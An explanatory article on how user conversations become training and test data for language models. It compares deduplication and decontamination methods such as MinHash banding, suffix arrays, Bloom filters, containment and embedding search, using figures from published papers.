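# Deduplicating AI training data against user conversations

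## How user conversations become training and test data

Developers train large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, on web pages, books, code, example dialogues, and human judgements about which of two answers is better. Some of the dialogues and judgements come from ordinary users of earlier models. A *user session* is one whole conversation of this kind, including any text the user pasted in and any feedback they gave. Much of the content of sessions also exists elsewhere, because people paste in news articles, exam questions and error messages, resend requests when the first answer disappoints, and copy prompts that thousands of others have copied. *Deduplication* means finding such repeated items in a dataset and removing, merging or down-weighting them.

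An *exact duplicate* matches another text character for character, usually after spaces and capitals are normalised. A *near-duplicate* shares most of its wording with another text, such as a newspaper article before and after corrections to its headline and one paragraph. A *semantic duplicate* has the same content in different words or another language, so simple text matching will miss it.

A text that appears a thousand times in the training data shapes the model more than anyone intended. Repetition can also increase *memorisation*, the model's ability to reproduce a training text exactly or nearly when suitably prompted, which is a worse problem when the text is a private conversation. Copies of a human judgement make one person's opinion look like the opinion of many. If a test question is also in the training data, a good score may reflect recall more than ability. Some repetition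 is useful, though. If ten thousand people ask about the same tax form, the developer learns something about what users need, and a cleaning step that keeps only one of those requests discards that information.

### The training stages and their records

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. Each record is one document, containing the text of a page with nothing marked as question or answer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training data, across all stages, contains more than ten trillion tokens of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. For example, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how Llama 3.1 405B Base,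 a pretrained model from Meta, correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then continues with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the pretrained model to answer prompts rather than just continue text. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but each record now contains a prompt, sometimes with earlier turns of a conversation, and an answer to imitate. Developers commonly mask the text before the answer, so the model reads it but isn't trained to reproduce it. An article in a masked prompt therefore serves only as context, whereas in pretraining the model is trained to predict every word of it. Lambert notes that a few thousand SFT examples can change a model substantially, so a few repeated examples should have more effect here than among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

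*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) adds two more stages. In the first, reward modelling, each record is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. A *reward model* learns from many such pairs to score any answer, using a loss function that pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. In the second, reinforcement learning, each record is only a prompt. The language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

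Pipelines vary between developers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For tasks such as mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned score with an automatic check. Each record therefore also holds a known answer or a program that tests the model's work, which makes it look very much like a benchmark question.

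### One session, several records

Suppose a user pastes a 900-word newspaper article about a council vote on a new harbour wall and asks for a three-sentence summary. The interface shows two answers. Answer A is accurate but has five sentences. Answer B has three sentences but gets the day of the vote wrong. The user picks B, then writes, "The vote was on Tuesday, not Thursday." A developer with permission to use this session could draw all of the following from it.

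| Use | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The transcript as plain text; the article alone may already be there from a web crawl |
| SFT | Article and request as the prompt, answer B as the answer to imitate |
| Reward modelling | Article and request, both answers, and the mark on B |
| Reinforcement learning | Article and request only |
| Testing | Article and request, kept out of training, perhaps with the user's choice as a reference |

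B gives the wrong day, so it is a poor SFT example, but it is still usable as half of a preference pair. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, the chosen answer is often just the better of those available, and a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong. A pipeline that copies every chosen answer into the SFT set would teach the model B's error.

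Longer conversations create more copies of any text the user pastes in. Lambert describes how training teams unroll a conversation, turning each exchange into a prompt that includes everything before it. If the user asks three more questions about the harbour wall, one paste of the article becomes four records that all contain it. Preference data also works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer may keep the old prompt and generate new answers for the next model, which puts the article into another dataset.

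### How a session yields preferences

The harbour session contains an explicit comparison, the most direct kind of preference. Paid annotators often record their preferences on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a simple winner, while ordinary users just click on the answer they prefer. Lambert reproduces a pair of answers from an earlier version of ChatGPT that were very close in content, and takes the pair as a sign of how noisy such choices are. Some applications use these clicks as training data, while others use them only as test data, to compare models.

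A rating applies to a single answer and is either a thumbs up or down or a score from one to five. A developer who has ratings for several answers to the same prompt can pair the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, as was done with the UltraFeedback dataset. Some training algorithms can use a single thumbs up or down directly, without a pair.

It is hard to establish how much of this data comes from ordinary users. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets behind the most popular models, and consumer use is another source. Lambert also says the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown.

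Most users don't compare or rate answers, but they do react to them. The correction about Tuesday, for example, is an unprompted judgement on answer B. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (February 2026) built a reward model entirely from such reactions, using WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They first drew 10,000 exchanges and had a language model classify each user's next message. About 82% of the messages expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

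To get more out of such thin material, the researchers sorted reactions into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The user's remark about Tuesday would count as error correction. The classifier defaulted to neutral unless it had strong evidence. Peng and colleagues then relabelled neutral messages as positive if they closely resembled a positive message within two turns in the same conversation, which recovered about 12,310 records. They measured the resemblance with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In a second pass, they looked for users who had complained when a model rightly refused a harmful request, and corrected about 572 labels. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they had roughly 186,000 records. Each holds the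 conversation so far, the user's request, a single model answer and a label from 1 to 4, so the dataset contains no pairs of answers.

The larger version of the resulting reward model scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. Seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison scored higher. On the hard portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether length and style mislead a reward model, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the others. User reactions clearly carry usable information about quality, but the paper's "comparable or even superior" is a generous description of the RewardBench result.

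When the researchers left out the correction of those 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, the smaller version's accuracy on items where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, well below chance, though its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%. If so few labels can change a reward model this much, it matters how many times each one repeats. A second finding is also relevant to copies: among training sets of equal size, those drawn from ten times as many users consistently produced better models. The mining step adds records within two turns of a similar one in the same conversation, so the later record's history contains the earlier exchange. A deduplication tool would flag many of these records as near-copies, even though the researchers added them on purpose.

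### What developers disclose

Anthropic's transparency hub (2026) has a short training-data statement for each model. As of 2 October 2026, the statements for its three 5.5 models describe user data differently. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic lists user data that came with feedback or bug reports, or that users explicitly permitted for training. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the mix "may also include" such data. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models, the entry is "user data". These may only be differences in wording. Anthropic's separate notice on model training also lists conversations flagged for violating its usage policy. All three model statements list deduplication as one of several cleaning methods, but none specifies which data Anthropic compared with which.

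OpenAI published its fullest statement on the subject because the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content on an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) traces this requirement to the aim of letting people exercise their copyright and data protection rights. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, which also covers later releases in that model's lifecycle, OpenAI ticks "no" for training on interactions with the model and "yes" for interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. These answers seem inconsistent, but OpenAI presumably reads the first question as being about GPT-6 Astra alone, which was not yet on the EU market at the date of the summary. The summary mentions deduplication only once, for public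 datasets from third parties. Its section on user data mentions filters for personal information but not the removal of duplicates.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists both data from users of Google's products and user interactions with the model as training data. It names deduplication as one of the processing steps for the training data as a whole. Google's July 2026 EU summary for Gemma 4, an open model, gives user chats with the Gemini apps as an example of the model's training data sources, so conversations with one model can end up in the training data of another.

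American rules have not led companies to disclose much more. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures under California's Training Data Transparency Act as broad and generalised. Outsiders can establish that these companies train on some user sessions and deduplicate some data.

### What gets compared with what

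The vagueness matters because "deduplication" can refer to three different comparisons, and a developer may do one thoroughly and skip another.

A developer adding new sessions to its data can compare them with the existing training corpus. The harbour article is probably already in the corpus, perhaps dozens of times if other newspapers reprinted it, but the request, the two answers and the user's choice are new. Discarding the whole session because most of its words are old would lose this new material, while keeping the whole session would add another copy of the article. It probably makes sense to compare units smaller than a session, but the developer has to choose the unit.

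Sessions can also duplicate one another. Hundreds of people may have pasted the article on the morning it appeared, and some will have asked for the same three-sentence response. Merging their records requires deciding how to count their choices. A hundred votes for short answers are weaker evidence if one person's script cast them than if a hundred people did. The training record may not show who cast them. OpenAI, for instance, separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts before using them to improve its models. This protects privacy but removes the easiest way to tell whether many people made the same request or one person repeated it.

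The remaining comparison is between the training corpus and sessions reserved for testing, which form a *held-out set*. One use of this set is to replay the users' side of old conversations to a new model and examine its replies. Reserving the sessions does not by itself keep their contents out of training. If one user's harbour session goes into the held-out set and another's goes into the SFT data, the model is tested on material it was trained on.

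Removing training data that overlaps with the material used to test the model is called *decontamination*. Google, in an overview of the Gemini app, describes searching its training corpus for evaluation data and removing it before training. The tools are often the same as for deduplication, but deduplication only addresses repetition within the training data. A corpus that contains every text exactly once could still include an entire test. A thousand copies of the harbour article, on the other hand, would not contaminate a chemistry test.

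Timing makes user sessions harder to decontaminate than benchmarks. A benchmark usually exists before training begins, so the developer can search the training data for it. A user session may arrive after pretraining has finished and contain an article the model was trained on. The developer can no longer remove the article from the training run, so the practical remedy is to drop the session from the test.

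## Algorithms for finding exact and near copies

Developers use much the same algorithms for all three comparisons. The algorithms differ in what they count as a copy. Much of the engineering is meant to avoid comparing every text with every other, because ten billion documents make about 5 × 10^19 pairs. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took five days on a 32-core machine to compare all the pairs in a sample of only three million web documents.

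### Hashing whole records

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and if the number is long enough, two different texts practically never share one. To find exact duplicates, a program normalises each record, hashes it and looks the hash up in a table of earlier hashes. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) describes how CCNet, a pipeline used for Meta's Llama models, lowercases all letters and strips special Unicode characters before hashing. CCNet also splits each document at its line breaks and hashes the pieces separately, so it can find repeated paragraphs as well as repeated documents.

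Finding exact copies by hashing needs only one pass over the data and a few bytes per record. The 128-bit hashes for ten billion records take up 160 GB. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, calls this step technically redundant, since the near-duplicate search that follows should catch the same copies. The team ran it anyway, and it removed 66% of the web documents before the more compute-intensive work began.

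Two texts that still differ after normalisation get unrelated hashes. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports two copies of a sentence about moving to California, from a set of news sentences, that differ by little more than a comma. Stripping punctuation would make them match. But every rule of this kind also merges some texts that should stay separate. For example, a rule that ignores whitespace would merge two Python programs that differ only in their indentation.

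Exact matching probably misses most of the repetition in user prompts. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test on 13,197 WildChat prompts in which exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates, while MinHash, the near-duplicate method described below, flagged 31.32% even at a strict threshold of 0.9. Very short prompts may explain some of the gap. The test compared runs of three words, and a prompt of one or two words has none, so whether it counts as a duplicate depends on how the software treats an empty set.

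### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter can replace the hash table and uses less memory. It is a long row of bits, all initially 0. To add an item, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a new item, the program computes its positions the same way and checks the bits there. If any bit is 0, the item is certainly new. If all are 1, the item is probably a repeat, although other items may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an exact copy, but it sometimes flags a new text as one.

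The developer chooses the filter's false-match rate, p, in advance. For n items, the filter needs -n ln(p) / (ln 2)^2 bits, or about 24 bits per item if p is one in 100,000. Ten billion records then take 30 GB instead of 160 GB, but up to 100,000 of them are wrongly deleted. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) found that the rate climbs once more items arrive than the developer planned for. The filter also doesn't record which item set which bit, so nobody can look up the earlier text behind a match, or remove a dataset without rebuilding the filter.

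Some pipelines, including versions used for the open datasets Dolma and DataComp-LM, store n-grams in the filter instead of whole records. The program looks up each n-gram in a paragraph and drops the paragraph if the share already in the filter exceeds a threshold. *DataComp-LM* (2024) points out that this defines a duplicate differently from MinHash, which compares one document with another. The n-gram filter compares each paragraph with the whole corpus, so it can remove a paragraph whose phrases appeared across many different pages, even if no single page resembles it.

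Khan and colleagues tested both n-gram methods on 50,000 scientific papers, including duplicates they had made by extracting the same paper with different software or cutting it short. The n-gram methods found most of the duplicates but also flagged many originals as duplicates, especially when duplicates were rare. Dolma's other method, which matches whole paragraphs exactly, found fewer than 40% of the duplicates. The DataComp-LM method took almost three hours. The researchers had rewritten all the methods in Python for a fair comparison, so the original software may well be faster.

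### Suffix arrays for long shared passages

Hashing whole records misses text that repeats in only part of a record. A suffix array finds any long passage that occurs more than once, anywhere in the data. To build one, a program joins all the documents into one sequence and sorts its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from any position to the end of the sequence. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with "banana", whose sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin alike end up next to each other, so the repeated "ana" appears at the start of both the second and third entries. A single scan down the sorted list finds every repeat above a chosen length.

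That paper sets the length at 50 tokens. The researchers inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no false ones, and doubled the length to be safe. The method's main requirement is memory. For C4, a 350 GB web dataset, the suffix array took up 1.5 TB, and building it took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The text itself also has to fit in memory.

The suffix array method finds no part of a copy that has one word changed in every 40 tokens. It also misses short texts. In a dataset of single news sentences, 90% of which were under 50 tokens long, it removed about an eighth as much as MinHash did.

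Deleting repeated passages can also leave scraps of unique text between them. *Olmo 3* therefore deletes a whole span, including the scraps, if it has a repeated 500-byte sequence at each end and such sequences cover at least 80% of it. This is reasonable for the menus and notices on web pages, but in a user session it could delete the article the user pasted and keep the request to summarise it.

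### MinHash and Jaccard similarity

MinHash is the usual way to find whole documents that are nearly the same. Andrei Broder published it in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista used it to drop duplicate pages from its results. Khan and colleagues list GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose training data was deduplicated with it.

The program first turns each text into a set of *shingles*, or n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words, tokens or characters. The sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to rebuild the harbour wall" has ten words and so eight three-word shingles, from "the council voted" to "the harbour wall". Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" changes three of them, so the two versions share five shingles out of eleven distinct ones.

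The *Jaccard similarity* of two sets A and B is the number of shingles in both, divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the two harbour sentences this is 5/11, or 0.45. With five-word shingles it falls to 1/11, or 0.09. The same correction in a 900-word article leaves the similarity at about 0.99, even with five-word shingles. A small edit lowers the similarity much more in a short document than in a long one, which is awkward for user prompts, since many are only a sentence long. Because the measure compares sets, it is also unaffected by how often a shingle occurs or by the order of the text beyond the length of a shingle.

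Computing the similarity of every pair would take far too long, so MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each document. The two harbour sentences have eleven different shingles between them, and each is equally likely to get the lowest number. If one of the five shared shingles gets it, both sentences have the same minimum. If one of the other six gets it, the minimums differ, because only one sentence contains that shingle. The minimums therefore agree with probability 5/11, which is the Jaccard similarity, and the same argument works for any two sets.

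With one hash function, the two texts' minimums either match or don't. The program repeats the procedure with many functions and uses the share of minimums that match as an estimate of the similarity. With k functions and a true similarity of J, the standard error is the square root of J(1 - J)/k. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, calculates an error of about 0.06 for 64 functions and a similarity of 0.5. The signature is the same length however long the text is.

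### Banding

Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still as many pairs to check as before. *Locality-sensitive hashing* reduces that number by grouping texts so that similar ones tend to end up together. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r hashes each. Two documents become a candidate pair only if they agree on every hash in at least one band. The program can find these pairs by looking up bands in a table, just as it looks up the hashes of whole records.

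The chance that two documents of similarity s become a candidate pair follows in four steps:

- All r hashes in a given band agree with probability s^r.
- The band therefore fails to match with probability 1 - s^r.
- All b bands fail with probability (1 - s^r)^b.
- At least one band matches with probability P = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 hashes to build FineWeb, a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens. If two pages have a similarity of 0.8, all 8 hashes in a given band match with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.168. The probability that none of the 14 bands match is 0.832^14, or about 0.076, so the program flags the pair 92% of the time. The same calculation gives 77% at a similarity of 0.75, 56% at 0.7 and about 5% at 0.5. The probability rises along a curve, without a sharp threshold, and is steep near a similarity of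 (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.72 for b = 14 bands of r = 8 hashes.

Putting more hashes in each band makes a pair less likely to match and moves the curve towards higher similarities. Adding bands has the opposite effect because it gives a pair more chances to match. Increasing both makes the curve steeper. The table applies the formula to the settings of five projects, including *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), a large web dataset.

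| Bands × hashes | Used by | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 4 | *SomaliWeb v1* | 64% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 8 × 8 | *Wieszcz-XIX* | 3% | 38% | 57% | 77% |
| 14 × 8 | Penedo and colleagues | 5% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 26 × 11 | *Olmo 3* | 1% | 41% | 67% | 90% |
| 450 × 20 | *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* | under 0.1% | 30% | 76% | 99% |

(The Somali paper itself prints 63% and 98% for similarities of 0.5 and 0.8, slightly less than its own formula gives. Some papers, including the RefinedWeb one, also use the letters b and r the other way round.)

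The Somali and Polish projects both compute 64 hashes per document and aim for a similarity threshold of 0.8. The Polish setting misses 23% of the pairs exactly at that threshold. The Somali setting misses almost none of them but accepts nearly two-thirds of the pairs at 0.5 as candidates. This is acceptable because the Somali team then computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and discards those below 0.8. Lee and colleagues also check edit similarity, which falls as more tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Penedo and colleagues treat every candidate pair as a duplicate, so the 5% of pairs at a similarity of 0.5 that their settings let through lead to deletions. They considered using RefinedWeb's 9,000 hashes, which give a much sharper cut-off, but decided that using less computing and storage justified the uncertainty.

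A final check can remove false matches but can't recover pairs that the bands missed. In Bore and colleagues' three-million-document sample, a standard MinHash pipeline found 92% of the near-duplicates that the full comparison had found, and took two hours instead of five days. In Khan and colleagues' tests on scientific papers, MinHash found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates and made few false matches. It did better overall than the n-gram and paragraph methods, except when duplicates made up more than about 60% of the collection.

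MinHash also makes errors that no choice of b and r will fix, because it compares wording. A paraphrase shares few shingles with its original, and two prompts written on the same template may share most of their shingles even when the users want different things. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset of prompts for image generators, reports not using MinHash because the prompts had similar phrasing and often differed in one critical detail.

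### Linking matches into clusters

MinHash outputs a list of document pairs, but a developer has to decide which documents to delete. The common solution is to link all matching pairs into clusters and keep one document from each. If A matches C and C matches B, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match.

Clustering texts through chains of matches can join texts that have no shingles in common. Suppose a page has 100 shingles and each revision replaces ten of the original shingles with new ones. Neighbouring versions share 90 shingles out of 110, a similarity of 0.82. After two revisions the similarity to the original is 0.67, and after ten it is zero. If the crawler saved all eleven versions and the program matched each to the next, they would form one cluster, and the program would remove ten of them.

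Lee and colleagues found that most near-duplicate clusters in C4 were single pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. Many of the near-duplicates they looked at were computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. *Olmo 3* rechecks each cluster after linking. It computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents and applies a stricter MinHash setting, with 200 bands of 31 hashes, to larger ones.

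Yang and colleagues' program handles each band separately, keeps the earliest document in every group that shares a band, and marks the rest for deletion. It doesn't build clusters, because common boilerplate would make some of them enormous. This saves memory but doesn't fully avoid the chaining problem. If the program deletes C because it matches A, and B because it matches C, no close copy of B remains.

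### SimHash

SimHash, which dates from 2002, compresses a document much further. It hashes each word or shingle to, say, 64 bits and keeps a total for each of the 64 positions. For each hash, it adds one to a position's total if the bit there is 1 and subtracts one if the bit is 0. The document's fingerprint has a 1 wherever the final total is positive. Similar texts produce similar totals, so their fingerprints differ in only a few bits.

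A SimHash fingerprint takes eight bytes, compared with several hundred for a typical MinHash signature. The share of bits that differ between two fingerprints estimates the angle between the two texts' shingle counts, but 64 bits give only a rough estimate. SimHash works best for pages that are almost identical. A limit of three differing bits corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Penedo and colleagues report that ROOTS, a multilingual training corpus, was deduplicated with SimHash.

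### Containment

Jaccard similarity is a poor guide when one text is much longer than the other. *Containment* is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in another:

C(A in B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Unlike Jaccard similarity, containment depends on the order of the two texts. Suppose a poem has 200 shingles and an anthology that includes it has 20,000. The containment of the poem in the anthology is 1, and the containment of the anthology in the poem is 0.01. The Jaccard similarity is also 0.01, so 14 bands of 8 hashes have practically no chance of producing a match. The same problem occurs when an article is pasted into a long conversation.

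MinHash can leave behind documents that share much of their text with the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that, in a Polish corpus from which MinHash had removed 418 near-duplicates, 180 of the 2,944 documents intended to be kept out of training (about 6%) were still at least half contained in the training text. The researchers moved these back to the training set. Containment may also help explain why Khan and colleagues found that a Jaccard threshold of 0.5 worked better than stricter ones. Some of their duplicates were truncated papers, and a paper cut to half its length has a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.5 to the original, even though the original contains all of it.

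Banding does not help to find a short text inside a long one, so the program usually needs an index of all the n-grams on one side. The n-gram Bloom filters described above are such an index, and they in effect measure containment in the whole corpus. Indexing is more practical when one side is small, as with a benchmark, and developers' n-gram rules for decontaminating benchmarks take this approach. The typical error is a false match on short or formulaic text. For example, a user's message that reads "thanks, now make it shorter" is fully contained in any conversation where someone else typed the same words.

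### Embedding search

None of these methods can find semantic duplicates. To find these, a program runs each text through an encoder, a neural network that outputs a vector called an embedding. It then compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. Pairs above a threshold count as duplicates.

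Running a neural network over every text takes far more computation than hashing it, and the number of pairs to compare is again a problem. SemDeDup, which Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for reducing that number by sorting the embeddings into clusters and comparing only texts in the same cluster. Similarly, *Fine-T2I* turned each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, divided the prompts into 128 groups, and removed duplicates within each group. It then applied a second stage, and both stages used a threshold of 0.8. About 5.6 million prompts remained. If the groups are equal in size, the grouping cuts the comparisons in the first stage by a factor of 128. But two paraphrases in different groups are not compared in that stage, however similar they are.

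The hard part is choosing a similarity threshold. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how often pairs were semantic duplicates at each level of cosine similarity, using 128,408 pairs of training texts and test items. The share was under 1% below a similarity of about 0.35 and rose fairly steadily above it. The paper suggests a practical cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6, but calls cosine similarity an imperfect proxy. Such a cut-off applies only to one encoder and one kind of text, since another encoder may give any two questions about tax a similarity of 0.6.

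*DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, uses two cosine similarity thresholds to remove near copies. After a MinHash pass, the researchers removed any training claim with a similarity of 0.70 or more to one they had already kept. They removed training claims that overlapped with the held-out set only if the similarity was at least 0.90 or MinHash matched them at 0.7. A training claim that paraphrased a test claim with a similarity of 0.85 could therefore stay, even though the same similarity to a kept training claim would have removed it. A fairer test would apply the stricter threshold to overlap with the held-out set.

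Embeddings produce false matches between texts on the same subject. For example, "Is ibuprofen safe with alcohol?" and "Is ibuprofen safe with aspirin?" are close in meaning but need different answers. Embeddings can also miss a copy that makes up a small part of a long document, because one list of numbers represents the whole text and many encoders only process the first few hundred tokens.

### A language model as final judge

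A developer can give a language model the doubtful pairs and a definition of a duplicate, and have it classify each pair. This should help most with pairs like the ibuprofen questions, which differ by a single word. The developer can also change the definition to suit the purpose. For example, two arithmetic problems with different numbers might count as separate training examples, but as duplicates if one of them is in a test.

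The cost of having a language model compare texts limits it to a short list of candidates. Even ten candidates for each of five million prompts would require 50 million calls to the model. The model can accept false matches or reject real ones, and its answers may vary with the wording of the instructions, so a developer would need to check a sample by hand. It also cannot recover pairs that the earlier search missed.

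### Collections that keep growing

Most of these methods were developed for fixed collections, but user sessions arrive every day, and each new batch must be compared with everything the developer has already accepted. Rerunning MinHash over the whole collection for each batch takes longer as the collection grows. In tests by Bore and colleagues on news sentences, a standard pipeline slowed from 7,823 documents a second to 139 as the collection grew to 30 million.

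The FOLD system stores accepted documents in a graph that links each one to its nearest neighbours. To check a new document, FOLD enters the graph and keeps moving to the neighbours most similar to the document. It retrieves the four closest documents it can find and rejects the new one if any of them has a similarity of at least 0.7. Otherwise, it adds the new document to the graph.

Ordinary MinHash similarity works badly in such a graph. Most pairs of documents have almost nothing in common, so many neighbours get the same low score and the search has no basis for choosing which to visit next. FOLD converts each signature of 112 hashes into a row of 4,096 bits, where each hash switches on one bit, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the rows. Different hashes sometimes switch on the same bit, which happens often enough to break ties but too rarely to create false duplicates. In a small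 test, this method linked new documents to 95% of their true nearest neighbours, compared with 51% for ordinary MinHash similarity.

With 30 million documents in the graph, FOLD found between 94% and 97% of the near-duplicates that the standard pipeline found. That pipeline had found only 92% of the near-duplicates in the full comparison, so FOLD's true share could be as low as 86%. In a longer run, FOLD still processed 574 documents a second at 50 million documents, or about 50 million a day on one machine. That might be enough for a stream of conversations, but ten billion web pages would take more than six months.

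The graph also has to stay in memory, which Yang and colleagues argue rules it out for very large collections. FOLD's code was not yet public, so they tested a stand-in with the same reported settings, and it exceeded their memory limit of 900 GiB at about 449 million documents. Their system, PUFFER, keeps MinHash bands as sorted lists on disk, at 128 bytes per document, and searches the lists for each new batch. It indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the hashes. In a complete run on 2.5 billion web documents, PUFFER removed about 2% of the first batch and about 40% of the last, because later batches had more earlier text to match.

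PUFFER can also remove a dataset from its index, which took between two milliseconds and about six minutes in the researchers' test. Removal does not restore documents that PUFFER rejected because they matched that dataset. It also works only on whole datasets, so a developer would need a finer-grained method to honour a user's request to delete one conversation.

Developers who don't need withdrawal can use methods that require fewer computing resources. Khan and colleagues' LSHBloom stores each band in a Bloom filter. On 39 million academic papers, it was nearly as accurate as ordinary MinHash but needed 11 GB of disk space and three hours, compared with over 200 GB and 37 hours. For semantic duplicates, *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing fine-tuning data, saves its embeddings between runs so it can check new samples against old ones.

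### Which copies each method finds

| Method | Finds | Misses | Flags wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole record | Copies identical after normalisation | Anything with a further change, even one character | Almost nothing, unless normalisation removes a real difference |
| Bloom filter of record hashes | The same copies, in less memory | The same | A small share of new records, which grows if the filter overfills |
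| Suffix array | Long word-for-word passages anywhere in a document | Short copies; passages with frequent small edits | Quotations and standard wording that belong in the text |
| MinHash | Whole documents with light edits | Short texts with one edit; a short text inside a long one; paraphrases | Different texts on one template; distant members of a cluster |
| SimHash | Almost identical documents | Moderately edited copies; paraphrases | Some short or formulaic texts |
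| Containment, including n-gram Bloom filters | A text or large excerpt inside a longer one | Paraphrases and translations | Short texts and common phrases |
| Embedding search | Paraphrases, and translations if the encoder handles both languages | A small copied part of a long document; pairs split between groups | Different questions on the same subject |
| Language model as judge | Whatever the instructions define, among the pairs it receives | Every pair the earlier search did not find | Varies with the model and the instructions |

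## Deduplicating pretraining corpora

The case for deduplicating pretraining data rests largely on a 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues. They used MinHash and a suffix array to look for duplicates in four datasets then in common use: C4, the news collection RealNews, English Wikipedia, and a benchmark made of single news sentences. C4 and RealNews had already been deduplicated with simpler methods. Even so, about 3% of the documents in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews had a near-duplicate, and repeated passages made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in RealNews. One garbled 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4's training text.

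The same passage occurred 61 times in C4's validation set, the text that researchers hold back to check how well a model predicts unseen writing. In all, 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.4% of those in RealNews had a near-duplicate in the training text. The effect on scores can be large. Transformer-XL, an existing model trained on the news sentences, had a perplexity of 10 on validation sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 24 on the rest. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

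The researchers then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt, and the researchers measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied exactly from the training data. After one pass over the data, the shares were 1.93%, 0.19% and 0.14%, respectively, which is the source of the often-quoted tenfold reduction. After a second pass, they were 1.57%, 0.26% and 0.17%, so the reductions were about sixfold and ninefold.

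Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and on Wikipedia it improved perplexity by almost three points. The researchers report "no observed disadvantages", but they also write that they did not investigate the negative consequences. They mention that the line crediting an author often repeats across documents, so deduplication might delete the credit and leave the rest of the text.

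### What later work confirmed and revised

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same three models and again found less copying of training data after deduplication. It also argues that any deduplication method fast enough to run on hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates.

According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), repeating a whole dataset up to about four times reduces a model's quality only slightly compared with training on new text. In one of the paper's experiments, small models did best after 59 passes over 100 million tokens, with or without further deduplication. The models trained on the deduplicated version had a higher error on test text, but that text came from ordinary C4, so the other models may have benefited from overlap between their training text and the test text.

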